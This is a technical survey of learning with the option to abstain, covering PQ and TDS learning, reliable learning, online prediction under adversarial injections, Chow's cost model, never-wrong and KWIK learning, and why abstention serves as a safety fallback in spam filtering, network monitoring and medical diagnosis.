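A simpler algorithm would skip the slices and look directly for a concept that accepts test inputs and rejects training inputs. Kalai and Kanade give a four-point example in which this fails. Let C be the homogeneous halfspaces in the plane, whose boundaries pass through the origin. Let P give equal weight to u = (1, 0) and −u, and let Q give equal weight to u, −u, v = (0, 1) and −v.

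The learner must answer on u and −u, since each makes up half of P. It must abstain on v and −v, since the labels of u and −u don't determine theirs. But every homogeneous halfspace accepts at least one of u and −u, so none can accept v or −v while rejecting both training points.

Slicing separates u from −u. For example, if c is the halfspace x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the negative slice contains only −u and −v. The halfspace x1 − x2 ≥ 0 contains −v but not −u. In the positive slice, it contains u but not v.

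| Point | Found in | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 (the classifier c) | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = (1, 0) | P and Q | + | + | + |
| v = (0, 1) | Q only | + | − | ? |
| −u = (−1, 0) | P and Q | − | − | − |
| −v = (0, −1) | Q only | − | + | ? |

In the mixture for the negative slice, −u appears with both labels, negative as a training example and positive as a test input. The reliable learner has to reject it because of the negative label. In the next round, −u is the only test input left in the slice, so the learner accepts nothing and the loop stops.

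### From PQ learning back to reliable learning

Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that a PQ learner can serve as a reliable learner. Labels in reliable learning can be arbitrary, but a PQ learner needs noise-free ones, so the reduction uses the negative examples as the labelled data and treats the positive examples as unlabelled test inputs. The best concept with no false positives, c+, labels every negative example correctly, so the labelled data are noise-free with c+ as the target. The reduction then runs the PQ learner and changes every "?" in its output to positive.

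For the ten points on a line from the first example, the negative examples are at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, and the learner sees the positive ones, at 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10, only as unlabelled inputs. Any halfspace that rejects all the negative examples also rejects 3, 6 and 7, because they lie between negative examples. It may accept or reject 9 and 10, so the PQ learner abstains there. Changing each "?" to positive gives a classifier that accepts exactly 9 and 10, as c+ does.

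A false positive occurs only if the PQ learner abstains or errs on an input from P, and both are rare. A false negative occurs only if c+ also misses the example, which happens at a rate of opt+, or if the PQ learner disagrees with c+ on an input from Q, which is also rare. Swapping the roles of positive and negative examples gives a negative reliable learner.

PQ learning and reliable learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Parities have a polynomial-time PQ learner, but conjunctions probably don't. If LPN is hard, learning under an arbitrary shift with the option to abstain is easier than agnostic learning without a shift. A learner that must always predict cannot handle an arbitrary shift, however much data and time it has.

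### Rejecting a whole test set

A less precise way to abstain is to refuse the entire test set. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner sees the same data as in PQ learning. It either rejects the test set or accepts it and returns a classifier that answers on every input and has error at most ε on Q. When P and Q are the same, the learner must accept with high probability.

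It is easy to turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by rejecting the test set if the PQ learner abstains on much more than a fraction ε of it, and otherwise replacing each "?" with an arbitrary answer. In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS learners can also be turned into PQ learners, provided they work under every distribution. This is surprising because a single verdict on a large test set doesn't identify which inputs caused the problem.

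Their reduction first runs the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, its classifier already meets the PQ requirements without any abstentions. If it rejects, it has noticed a difference between m test inputs and m training inputs, and the reduction turns this into a test for single inputs:

1. Start with m inputs from P, on which the learner almost always accepts.
2. Replace them with inputs from Q, one at a time. By the end, the probability of acceptance has fallen by some constant amount.
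3. At least one replacement must account for 1/m of the fall or more.
4. Keep the other m − 1 inputs fixed at that step. Whether the learner accepts now depends slightly on whether the one remaining input came from P or from Q.

This test is barely better than guessing, and standard boosting cannot strengthen it. Boosting reweights the data, and the TDS learner may accept the reweighted test set. The learner then returns a classifier that is accurate on the reweighted inputs but possibly not on the original ones. It provides no new test, so boosting cannot continue.

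Klivans and colleagues instead divide the input space into regions with a branching program. At each level, a weak test sends an input left or right. Inputs from P drift to one side and inputs from Q to the other. Since each test has an advantage of only about 1/m, the drift needs about m² levels to become reliable, much as detecting a slightly biased coin takes many tosses. The program runs the TDS learner again on the data that reach each point, and every region ends up as one of three kinds:

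| Region | Output | Why the output is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts the data there | Its classifier's answer | The classifier is accurate on test inputs in the region |
| Almost all inputs come from Q | ? | Few inputs from P are there, so abstentions on P are rare |
| Almost all inputs come from P | Any answer | Few inputs from Q are there, so errors on Q are rare |

The reduction is polynomial but very slow. With m = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the program has several million levels and up to about ten trillion branching points, even if the unknown constant in the bound is only 1.

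### Halfspaces, and a way around the hardness

The equivalence gave the first evidence that TDS learning of halfspaces is hard when P can be any distribution. By the same boosting argument that links conjunctions to DNF formulas, this task is at least as hard as PAC learning intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues describe learning intersections of even two halfspaces as a long-standing open problem.

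The problem remains hard even with a margin, meaning that no input lies very close to the boundary. Conjunctions on bits are halfspaces with a reasonable margin, and reliably learning them is as hard as learning DNF formulas. Efficient TDS learners for halfspaces exist when the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. The new result shows that some such assumption is necessary unless these open problems have efficient solutions.

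Allowing membership queries also avoids the hardness. Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces that works under every pair of distributions, provided it can ask for the label of any point before it sees the test inputs.

For a homogeneous halfspace with direction w, the learner queries random Gaussian points and averages each point multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. This average, suitably scaled, estimates w. Suppose the estimate is within γ/3 of w and all inputs have length 1. The learner answers only when the inner product of the estimate and the input is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value. The true inner product differs from this by at most γ/3, so it has the same sign and the answer is correct. The learner also answers every input at least γ from the boundary.

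Most of the training inputs may be much closer to the boundary than that, so the learner first applies a Forster transform, a change of coordinates that spreads the points out more evenly. For inputs with n coordinates, at least about 1/(4n) of the training inputs are then at least 1/(2√n) from the boundary. The learner handles these, removes them and repeats the procedure on the rest. With 100 coordinates and ε = 1%, about 2,100 rounds are enough.

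This learner never uses the test inputs, and with high probability all its answers are correct, which is more than PQ learning requires. But it needs a reliable source of labels for arbitrary points, including ones unlike any natural input. For example, a doctor could not label a random point in the space of all possible scans.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

PQ learning assumes that the labelled data all come from P and that the test inputs arrive together. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, drop both assumptions. In their adversarial injection model, inputs arrive one by one over T rounds. In each round, the input is either a fresh draw from a fixed distribution, called a clean input, or one that an adversary inserts. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label, which always follows the same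 concept f in C. It never finds out which inputs were clean. Its costs are:

| | Clean input | Inserted input |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | 1 | 0 |

In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) motivate these penalties with the example of processors that guess which branch a program will take and start work on it early. A processor that waits instead of guessing loses a speed-up on ordinary programs. On hostile programs, waiting is no worse than never guessing, while a wrong guess wastes work.

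A learner that must answer fails in this model even on thresholds, the concepts on [0, 1] that are positive from some unknown point t upwards. The adversary first inserts 0.5. If the learner answers positive, the correct label is negative, and t must be above 0.5. The adversary then inserts 0.75 and keeps inserting the midpoint of the range where t could still be, making the learner wrong in every round.

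The adversary must fix t in advance, but it can work out a deterministic learner's answers and choose t to contradict them all. If the learner randomises, a random t still makes it wrong half the time.

The Littlestone dimension of a concept class is the greatest depth of a binary tree of inputs in which every path, with the labels along it, fits some concept in the class. The number of mistakes an adversary can force is proportional to this dimension. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

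A learner that can abstain avoids this problem. It abstains on inputs between the largest negative input and the smallest positive input so far, and otherwise gives the only label that fits the data, so it never makes a mistake. Inserted inputs can only narrow this uncertain range. A clean input falls into the range only if it is the largest negative or smallest positive clean input so far, which has probability at most 2/(m + 1) after m earlier clean inputs. Over T rounds, the learner therefore abstains on at most about 2 · ln T clean inputs on average, or 28 in a million rounds.

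For most classes, a learner that never risks a mistake abstains too often. If the concepts are intervals and every input so far was negative, any new input might be inside a tiny interval, so this learner would abstain on it. Goel and colleagues' learner instead predicts negative for any input between two neighbouring negatives. If the prediction is wrong, the learner has found a point in the interval, so it can make this mistake only once.

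### When the learner knows the clean distribution

Goel and colleagues extended this idea of taking worthwhile risks to every class of finite VC dimension d, provided the learner knows the clean distribution. Their learner tracks the probability that the concepts still consistent with the data can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. It starts with k = d and lowers k as the remaining concepts become less varied.

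For each new input, the learner calculates what this probability would become under either label. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher value, so a mistake cuts the probability to less than 60% of its current value. Such cuts cannot happen often, and both values are rarely high enough to cause an abstention on a clean input. On average, the learner makes about d² · log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d clean inputs.

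In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues lowered both bounds by tracking a weighted sum of the probabilities for all k at once. Their learner makes at most 3.5 · d · ln T mistakes and abstains, on average, on at most two clean inputs. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound on mistakes falls from about 1,400 to 480, and the bound on abstentions from 60 to 2.

These learners need a lot of information about the clean distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that a simple way to estimate the necessary probabilities would take about T^O(d) samples.

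### The price of not knowing it

Without that knowledge, losses of order √T are unavoidable, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. Edelman and Goel prove this with a class whose inputs are the nodes of a large tree. Each concept labels the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf as positive and all other nodes as negative.

With T = 10,000, the adversary divides the rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are random picks from the 100 children of the current node on the path, and only one of those children is positive. The next block moves down to the children of that positive node. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary inserts the inputs in all the others. The learner cannot tell which block is clean.

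Each abstention therefore has a 1% chance of falling in the clean block, where it is penalized. A negative answer also has about a 1% chance of being wrong until the positive child has appeared, and in about 37% of the blocks it never appears. The learner therefore has about a 1% chance per round of a wrong answer or a penalized abstention for much of the time, and the expected total over the 10,000 rounds is at least 37. Over T rounds, the expected total is of order √T.

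A learner can make fewer mistakes by abstaining more often on clean inputs, and vice versa. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) shows that for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces either about T^α mistakes or about T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs. The paper also gives the first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension d. This learner combines many weaker ones, each based on a different guess about which past inputs were clean. At the best balance between mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs, both are of order T^(3/4), ignoring d and logarithms.

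Blanchard and colleagues closed this gap. Their learner makes about T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs, and they prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every class. Choosing α to balance mistakes and abstentions gives about √(d·T) of each. For d = 1 and a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

Both learners assume an oblivious adversary, which plans all its insertions in advance. An adaptive adversary reacts to the learner's answers and to the clean inputs so far. Against adaptive adversaries, the known guarantees cover only classes with extra structure, such as halfspaces. Whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against them appears to be open.

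Edelman and Goel contrast their total loss of about T^(2/3) for halfspaces in the plane with earlier work on data poisoning, where an attacker adds correctly labelled training examples to make a learner fail on a chosen test input. A learner that must always answer cannot reliably learn these halfspaces under such an attack. The comparison favours abstention, but the two settings also score errors differently. An attacker who uses many insertions to cause a single error succeeds in the poisoning setting but hardly raises the total loss in the injection model.

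### Arbitrary labels

All these online results assume that some concept in C labels every input correctly. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) removes this assumption. The adversary may choose every label, including those of clean inputs, and the learner's mistakes are compared with those of the best concept in C over all T rounds.

The learner uses brackets, which consist of two functions and abstain where the two differ. They have the same form as the sandwich classifiers of Kalai and colleagues. A concept lies inside a bracket if it is positive wherever both functions are positive and negative wherever both are negative. The bracket then either gives the same answer as the concept or abstains, so it never makes more mistakes than the concept, whatever the labels are.

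To keep abstentions on clean inputs rare, the learner uses only brackets whose two functions agree on every past input. These inputs include all the past clean ones, which the learner cannot identify. If the functions come from a class of limited VC dimension, they also agree on nearly all future clean inputs. Insertions can only add constraints on the brackets. The learner chooses among the brackets at random and lowers the weight of each one that makes a mistake. It rebuilds the collection of brackets at regular intervals.

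The next table gives the rates for halfspaces with n coordinates, against adaptive adversaries and up to constant factors.

| Labels | Mistakes | Abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Some halfspace is always right | T^α · n · log(nT) | T^(1−α) + n² · log n · (log T)² |
| Arbitrary | √(T^(1+α) · n · log(nT)) more than the best halfspace | T^(1−α) + n² · log n · (log T)² |

If n is fixed, α = 1/3 gives the best balance with arbitrary labels, and both quantities are then about T^(2/3). With noise-free labels, α = 1/2 is best, and both are about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring n and logarithms, each is about 10,000 with arbitrary labels and 1,000 with noise-free labels. Montasser obtains similar rates when the learner sees labels only in rounds where it answers, and extends the method to neural networks with threshold units.

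With arbitrary labels, this guarantee is much weaker than full reliability. If the best halfspace is wrong on 10% of the inputs, the learner may be wrong about as often, whereas a fully reliable learner must abstain enough to keep its errors below ε. The learner is also slow, because it keeps a weight for each of about (nT)^O(n) brackets. With 10 coordinates and a million rounds, that is about 10^70 weights even if the constant in the exponent is 1. This learner and one that must answer differ in the number of mistakes they make, not in computing time.

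## Counting examples and labels instead of time

The online models above count mistakes and abstentions separately. An older model, which C. K. Chow developed in papers from 1957 and 1970, puts both on one scale. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a correct answer has no penalty, and an abstention has a fixed penalty c. In this model, the option to abstain can greatly reduce the number of examples or labels a learner needs. But a learner that must never be wrong can need far more examples than one that always answers.

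### Chow's rule

Suppose an input is positive with probability q. On average, a positive answer costs 1 − q, a negative answer costs q, and an abstention costs c. The cheapest choice is therefore

- positive if q is above 1 − c
- negative if q is below c
- "?" in between.

At c = 0.2, the rule answers positive when q is above 80% and negative when q is below 20%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact value of q doesn't matter, since the answer is the same at 88% and at 96%. When the penalty for abstaining is 1/2 or more, abstaining never has a lower expected loss than the better of the two answers, whose expected loss is at most 1/2.

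The results on examples and labels use a penalty of 1/2 − p for abstaining, where p is small. At p = 0.01 the penalty is 0.49, only slightly below the average penalty of 0.5 for guessing by coin flip, so the rule abstains only when q is between 49% and 51%.

A learner doesn't know q and must learn from examples. In *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019) measure the learner's excess cost, which is its average cost minus opt, the lowest error rate of any concept in C. The labels may be arbitrary, as in agnostic learning, and the concept the learner is compared with always answers.

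### Why near-ties are expensive

*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) gives an example with a single input, whose label is positive with probability either 50.1% or 49.9%. The learner doesn't know which, and the wrong prediction has an excess error of 0.2 percentage points. A learner that must predict, and must come within 0.1 points of the best possible error rate, needs on the order of a million labels to find out which case holds (1/ε² for ε = 0.1%). If abstention is allowed and counts as 0.49 of an error, the learner needs no labels, because always abstaining gives an error of 49%, which is below the 49.9% of the best prediction.

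The same thing happens with whole classifiers. Suppose f and g disagree on a fraction D of the inputs, and the error rate of f is lower by Δ. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so f makes errors there on (D − Δ)/2 of all inputs. A partial classifier that abstains there and copies f elsewhere pays D · (1/2 − p) instead. Its cost minus the error rate of f is

Δ/2 − p·D.

If Δ is less than 2p·D, this is negative, and the partial classifier beats f even if f is the best concept in the class. With D = 20%, Δ = 0.2% and p = 0.01, it beats f by 0.1 percentage points.

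If Δ is larger than that, the learner has to work out which classifier is better, but the option to abstain makes this much easier. On n examples, chance moves the difference between the two observed error rates by about √(D/n), so the learner needs about D/Δ² examples to detect a difference of Δ. Since D is at most Δ/(2p), this is at most about 1/(2p·Δ) examples. Without the option to abstain, D can be close to 1, and the learner then needs about 1/Δ² examples.

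This calculation doesn't require noisy labels. Even if the labels follow a fixed rule that isn't in C, two concepts can still each be right on about half of the inputs where they differ. Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that a class of two functions is enough to produce the slow rate this way.

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy turn the idea into a learner:

1. On the first half of the sample, find the concept g with the fewest errors, and collect every concept whose error count is not clearly worse.
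2. For each collected concept f, form the partial classifier that gives the shared answer where f and g agree and "?" where they differ.
3. On the second half, pick the partial classifier with the lowest cost.

For a class of VC dimension d, the excess cost after n examples is at most a constant times

(d · log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (n·p).

For a learner that must always answer, the best general rate for the excess error is √(d/n). If the learner can abstain, the excess falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner also loses little if the option turns out to be useless, because replacing every "?" with a coin flip gives the √(d/n) rate, again up to a logarithmic factor.

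### Choosing which inputs to label

In active learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled inputs and selects which ones to have labelled, one at a time. The standard example is finding a cut point on a line. With noise-free labels, binary search finds the cut to within ε using about log(1/ε) labels. For ε = 0.01%, 14 labels are enough, while a learner with labels for randomly chosen inputs needs about 10,000.

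Noise removes this advantage. The single input with a probability near 50% requires about 1/ε² labels however the learner chooses them, because there is no other input to query. Kääriäinen concluded that we should not expect exponential savings in realistic settings.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy showed that abstention restores them. Their learner comes within ε of opt, at a price of 1/2 − p, with a number of labels of order

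(d·θ/p²) · log²(d/(p·ε·δ)).

The disagreement coefficient θ measures how widely the concepts close to the best one are spread. For a cut point, θ is at most 2, because two cuts that each differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of the inputs can only disagree inside a region of probability 2r. When θ is bounded, the number of labels is polylogarithmic in 1/ε. When θ is unbounded, the bound on labels is still at most about 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

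The three bounds compare as follows for cut points with an abstention penalty of 0.49, if we set all unknown constants to 1 and ignore the dependence on δ.

| Excess ε | Must answer | May abstain, random examples | May abstain, chooses what to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 117,000 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1.4 million | 2.7 million |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 17 million | 3.8 million |
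| 0.0001% | 1 trillion | 2.1 billion | 6.8 million |

The bounds for abstaining learners are higher in the top two rows only because they are weak there, since a learner can always ignore the option to abstain. The gain can appear only when ε is small, because replacing each "?" with a coin flip raises the average penalty by at most p. If ε is at least p, this turns an abstaining learner into one that always answers, with an excess of at most 2ε, so the abstaining learner can't have needed many fewer examples. With a lower penalty for abstaining, the gain appears at a larger ε. At a penalty of 0.4, the 0.01% row would read 100 million, 1.4 million and 27,000.

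These gains don't depend on any hardness assumption, so in that respect the evidence for them is stronger than any of the evidence about running time. The lower bound for learners that must answer comes from the statistics of nearly fair coins and would hold even if P equalled NP.

It also says little about running time. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's learner repeatedly has to find the concept with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard even for halfspaces. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, avoid this step by estimating probabilities. Their learner starts with a set of functions, each of which assigns to every input a probability that it is positive. The functions that still fit the labels well give a range of possible probabilities for each new input, and the range decides what happens next. At a price of 0.49:

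| Range for the new input | Action |
|---|---|
| 52% to 60% | Answer positive, no label needed |
| 49.5% to 50.4% | Abstain, no label needed |
| 47% to 53% | Ask for the label |

The learner requests a label only while the range contains 50% and extends below 49% or above 51%, so it never uses labels to decide which side of 50% a near-tie is on. An active learner that requests labels for every uncertain input can use them up on near-ties. Zhu and Nowak construct problems where such a learner still has an excess error of order 1/B after B labels, although their learner does far better.

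This efficiency depends on the strong assumption that one of the functions in the set gives the true probability for every input, though Zhu and Nowak relax this somewhat. Only the number of labels is polylogarithmic. The number of unlabelled inputs and the number of regression problems to solve still grow at least as fast as 1/ε. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) extends the label savings to neural networks.

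### Noise-free labels

When some concept in C labels every input correctly, there are no near-ties of this kind, and allowing abstention at a penalty of 0.49 hardly helps. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) determines how much abstention can help in this case, for every class and every penalty.

Jiang's setting comes from a proposal for testing language models. At a confidence threshold t, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so answering scores at least as well as abstaining on average only if the answer is correct with probability at least t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9. Relative to a perfect score, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses K = 1/(1 − t) points, which is 10 in this example. Dividing both losses by K gives Chow's model with a loss of 1/K for abstaining.

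Jiang proves that abstention reduces the worst-case expected loss by a factor of at most K/2, and not at all for t up to 1/2. At t = 0.51, K/2 is 1.02, so the loss falls by at most about 2%. At t = 0.9, it can fall by as much as a factor of 5.

Whether a class gets this gain depends on what the learner is unsure about. With parities, both labels can be equally likely when the data don't determine an input's label. Guessing then has an average loss of K/2 and abstaining has a loss of 1, so parities get the full factor. With halfspaces in two or more dimensions, the data can leave the learner with a default answer and many possible exceptions. If each exception has probability 1/K, giving the default answer has an average loss of 1, the same as abstaining. For halfspaces, the gain stays below a fixed constant however large K is, provided n is large compared with K times the dimension. Conjunctions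 without negated bits are in between, with a gain of order log K.

### Learners that must never be wrong

As K grows without limit, Jiang's model becomes one that Rivest and Sloan (1988) proposed in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, two decades before Kalai, Kanade and Mansour's definition. The labels are noise-free, and the learner outputs a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Every "Yes" and "No" must be correct, and with probability at least 1 − δ the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

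A learner can avoid wrong answers by keeping every concept that fits the examples and answering only when all of them agree. The true concept is always among them, so every answer is correct. If the class has N concepts, and there are enough examples to bring each remaining concept within ε/N of the truth, then the learner abstains on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

That takes about (N/ε) · ln(N/δ) examples, which is fine for small classes. Rivest and Sloan used it to learn large circuits from a teacher who provides labels for one gate at a time. Each gate is an AND or an OR of two earlier values or their negations, so it has only polynomially many candidates.

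When the class is exponentially large, the concepts still consistent with the examples may each be close to the truth, yet on almost every input some of them may disagree. For example, the class could be conjunctions of unnegated bits on 100 bits, with inputs restricted to strings with exactly 50 ones. For each such string, the AND of its 50 true bits accepts that string and no other. If the true concept is the AND of all 100 bits, every example is negative, and each new string could still be the single positive one. The learner has to abstain on every string it hasn't seen, and there are about 10²⁹ of them, whereas a PAC learner answers negative.

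According to Jiang, Jyrki Kivinen proved in 1995 that learning conjunctions of this kind in Rivest and Sloan's sense takes more than polynomially many examples, and that no finite number is enough for rectangles in two or more dimensions. Knowing the distribution of the inputs doesn't necessarily help. Kalai and Kanade report that Kivinen had already shown in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions* (1990) that rectangles require exponentially many examples under uniform distributions.

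The star number s of the class determines how many examples a never-wrong learner needs. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which some concept can be changed at any single input, leaving the rest of the set the same, to match another concept in the class. After n examples, the worst-case abstention rate of the best never-wrong learner is at most min(s, n + 1)/(n + 1) and at least about 18% of that bound. The table compares the number of examples this implies with the rough PAC count of d/ε, with ε = 1% and constants ignored.

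| Class | PAC: wrong on at most 1% | Never wrong: abstains on at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut points on a line | 100 | 200 |
| Parities on 100 bits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conjunctions of unnegated bits, 100 bits | 10,000 | More than 10²⁹ |
| Halfspaces in the plane | 300 | No number is enough |

When the inputs lie on a circle, a halfspace can contain any single point and exclude any finite set of others. So if all the examples are negative, a new point could still be positive, however many examples there are.

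Never-wrong learning is almost as easy as PAC learning for parities, again by linear algebra. But for conjunctions and halfspaces, which are among the easiest classes to PAC learn, it is impossible or nearly so. Conjunctions are also hard to learn reliably in Kalai, Kanade and Mansour's sense, but that difficulty is computational, since a modest sample contains enough information. A never-wrong learner of conjunctions or halfspaces can't get enough information from such a sample, even with unlimited computing time.

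### "Knows what it knows"

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed an online version in 2008 called "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. An adversary picks the inputs one at a time, and the learner answers or says "I don't know", then sees the correct label. The learner must make no mistakes and tries to say "I don't know" as rarely as possible. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as the case where the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention.

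In this model, learning with the option to abstain is never easier than learning that must always answer, and it can be much harder. As *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes, a KWIK learner that abstains at most B times becomes a learner that makes at most B mistakes if it guesses whenever it would have said "I don't know". Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show how much harder abstaining can be in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, with the example of concepts that accept exactly one n-bit string. A learner that must answer can say "negative" until its first mistake, which reveals the accepted string, so it makes only one mistake, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times.

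Sayedi and colleagues then allow the learner k mistakes. For k = 1 and a class of N concepts, the learner counts how many of the surviving concepts would label the new input positive and how many negative. If the smaller group has at least √N members, the learner abstains, and at least √N concepts are eliminated whatever the label is. That can happen at most √N times. If the smaller group has fewer members, the learner predicts the majority label. A mistake then leaves fewer than √N concepts, and from there the learner abstains whenever the remaining concepts disagree. In general, allowing k mistakes reduces the number of abstentions to at most (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)).

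| Mistakes allowed, N = 2²⁰ | Abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 305 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 20 | 0 |

Allowing the first mistake reduces this bound on abstentions by more than 99.8%. The method has to count surviving concepts, which is slow for large classes, but Sayedi and colleagues give a fast alternative for disjunctions of unnegated bits. On n bits, a learner that must always predict can be forced to make n mistakes. Their learner makes M mistakes, where M is at most n/2, and abstains at most n − 2M times. If an abstention is penalized less than a mistake, their learner's worst-case penalty is strictly lower than that of a learner that must always predict.

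Allowing a few mistakes doesn't make every class learnable. Montasser points out that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn with abstention when an adversary picks every input, which is one reason to study the adversarial injection model instead.

### Errors, benchmarks and prices

The definitions that produce these opposite results differ in a few places.

| Model | Wrong answers | Compared with | Abstentions |
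|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's, at a price near 1/2 | Cost 1 each | Best concept that always answers | Cost slightly less than 1/2 each |
| Fully reliable | At most a fraction ε | Best error-free pair | At most opt? + ε |
| Rivest and Sloan's | None | The true concept | At most a fraction ε |
| KWIK | None | The true concept | As few as possible, on the worst sequence |

The error allowance matters most. On the strings with 50 ones, a fully reliable learner with ε = 1% can answer "negative" everywhere after about 460 negative examples in a row. If more than 1% of the inputs were positive, it would have seen a positive example by then with probability 99%. Without the allowance, it would need about 10²⁹ examples. The allowance can be tiny, as long as it isn't zero, because Jiang's rates for conjunctions and rectangles are polynomial in the dimension at every fixed t below 1.

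Depending on the benchmark, near-ties either disappear or move to different probabilities. Radu Herbei and Marten Wegkamp compared learners with rules that may also abstain, and *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) lists their 2006 convergence rates among the main results for Chow's model. Zhu and Nowak show how letting the benchmark abstain affects the single-input example. Suppose abstaining incurs a loss of 0.49 and the input is positive with a probability slightly above or slightly below 49%. The best rule abstains if the probability is above 49% and answers "negative" if it is below, and telling the two cases apart again takes about 1/ε² labels. Against this benchmark, a learner can reach the 1/n rate only if few inputs have probabilities close to Chow's thresholds. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy get that rate for every distribution because their benchmark must always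 answer, so only the learner benefits from the option to abstain.

The comparison would be unfair if the penalty for abstaining were low. In the example of ten points on a line, opt is 20%. At a penalty of 0.1, a learner that abstains on everything has a loss of 10% and beats the benchmark without seeing any data. At 0.49, abstaining on everything gives a loss of 49%, and a learner can come close to 20% only by answering most of the time.

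## Why abstention is treated as a safety behaviour

Chow's model assigns a loss to each abstention but leaves out what happens afterwards. A wrong answer can easily go unnoticed because it looks just like a right one. An "unknown" is visible, and the people who run the system can decide in advance what it should trigger, such as a human check or a safe default.

Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans, always gives a diagnosis and is wrong on 30 of them. Nothing marks those 30, so a doctor who wants to find them has to recheck all 1,000. Another program abstains on 100 scans and is wrong on 2 of the other 900. The doctor can check only the 100, and 2 errors remain. Abstaining helps in this way only if the program meets both conditions of full reliability. If it abstained on 900 scans, the doctor would have to diagnose most of them, and if its answers were often wrong, the doctor would have to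 recheck those too.

Fabricated legal citations are a current example of errors that look like correct answers. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One order imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on attorneys who submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

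### Three cases and their fallbacks

The theory of reliable learning starts from everyday cases, and each needs a different fallback.

A spam filter that blocks a legitimate message can do serious harm, while a spam message in the inbox is a nuisance, so the safe default is to deliver any message whose classification is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a DNF formula with a term for messages that contain "Nigeria", "bank", "transaction" and "million". Such a filter needs only positive reliability. It never has to output "?" because "not spam" is the fallback.

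By contrast, for a program that watches a network for failures, a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. A missed failure may bring the network down, while a false alarm wastes a technician's time. The safe default is to raise the alarm, so the program needs negative reliability.

Neither positive nor negative is a safe default for a medical test, because a wrong positive can lead to needless treatment and a wrong negative can leave a disease untreated. The fallback has to come from outside the classifier, such as a second test or a specialist's opinion, so this case calls for full reliability and a third output besides positive and negative. Kalai and colleagues add that if doubtful results are reported as inconclusive, doctors can rely on the rest.

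### Detecting ambiguous inputs

AI safety researchers took up abstention because a system may face situations that its training data do not cover. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem "inductive ambiguity identification". The system should detect when the training data do not determine the label of a new input, and ask a person, but only when necessary.

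Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on little data that the researchers became suspicious. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to measure brightness. Their second example is a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had made microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days. A classifier there told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

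In both stories, two rules fit the training data perfectly. A learner that kept track of both rules would detect that they disagree about a Soviet tank under clouds, and could request the label of one such picture. The label would rule out the brightness rule. But ordinary neural networks do not keep track of rival rules, and Taylor and colleagues call these networks "notoriously overconfident".

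The standard methods for tracking rival rules also have limits. Most assume either a very simple concept class or test inputs from a distribution that the learner could sample during training. If the Soviets heard about the classifier and disguised their tanks, the second assumption would fail. Another method, conformal prediction, outputs a set of labels that contains the true one, say, about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider that too weak for systems in which a single error could be very harmful. They want guarantees that the system makes no significant mistakes after some period.

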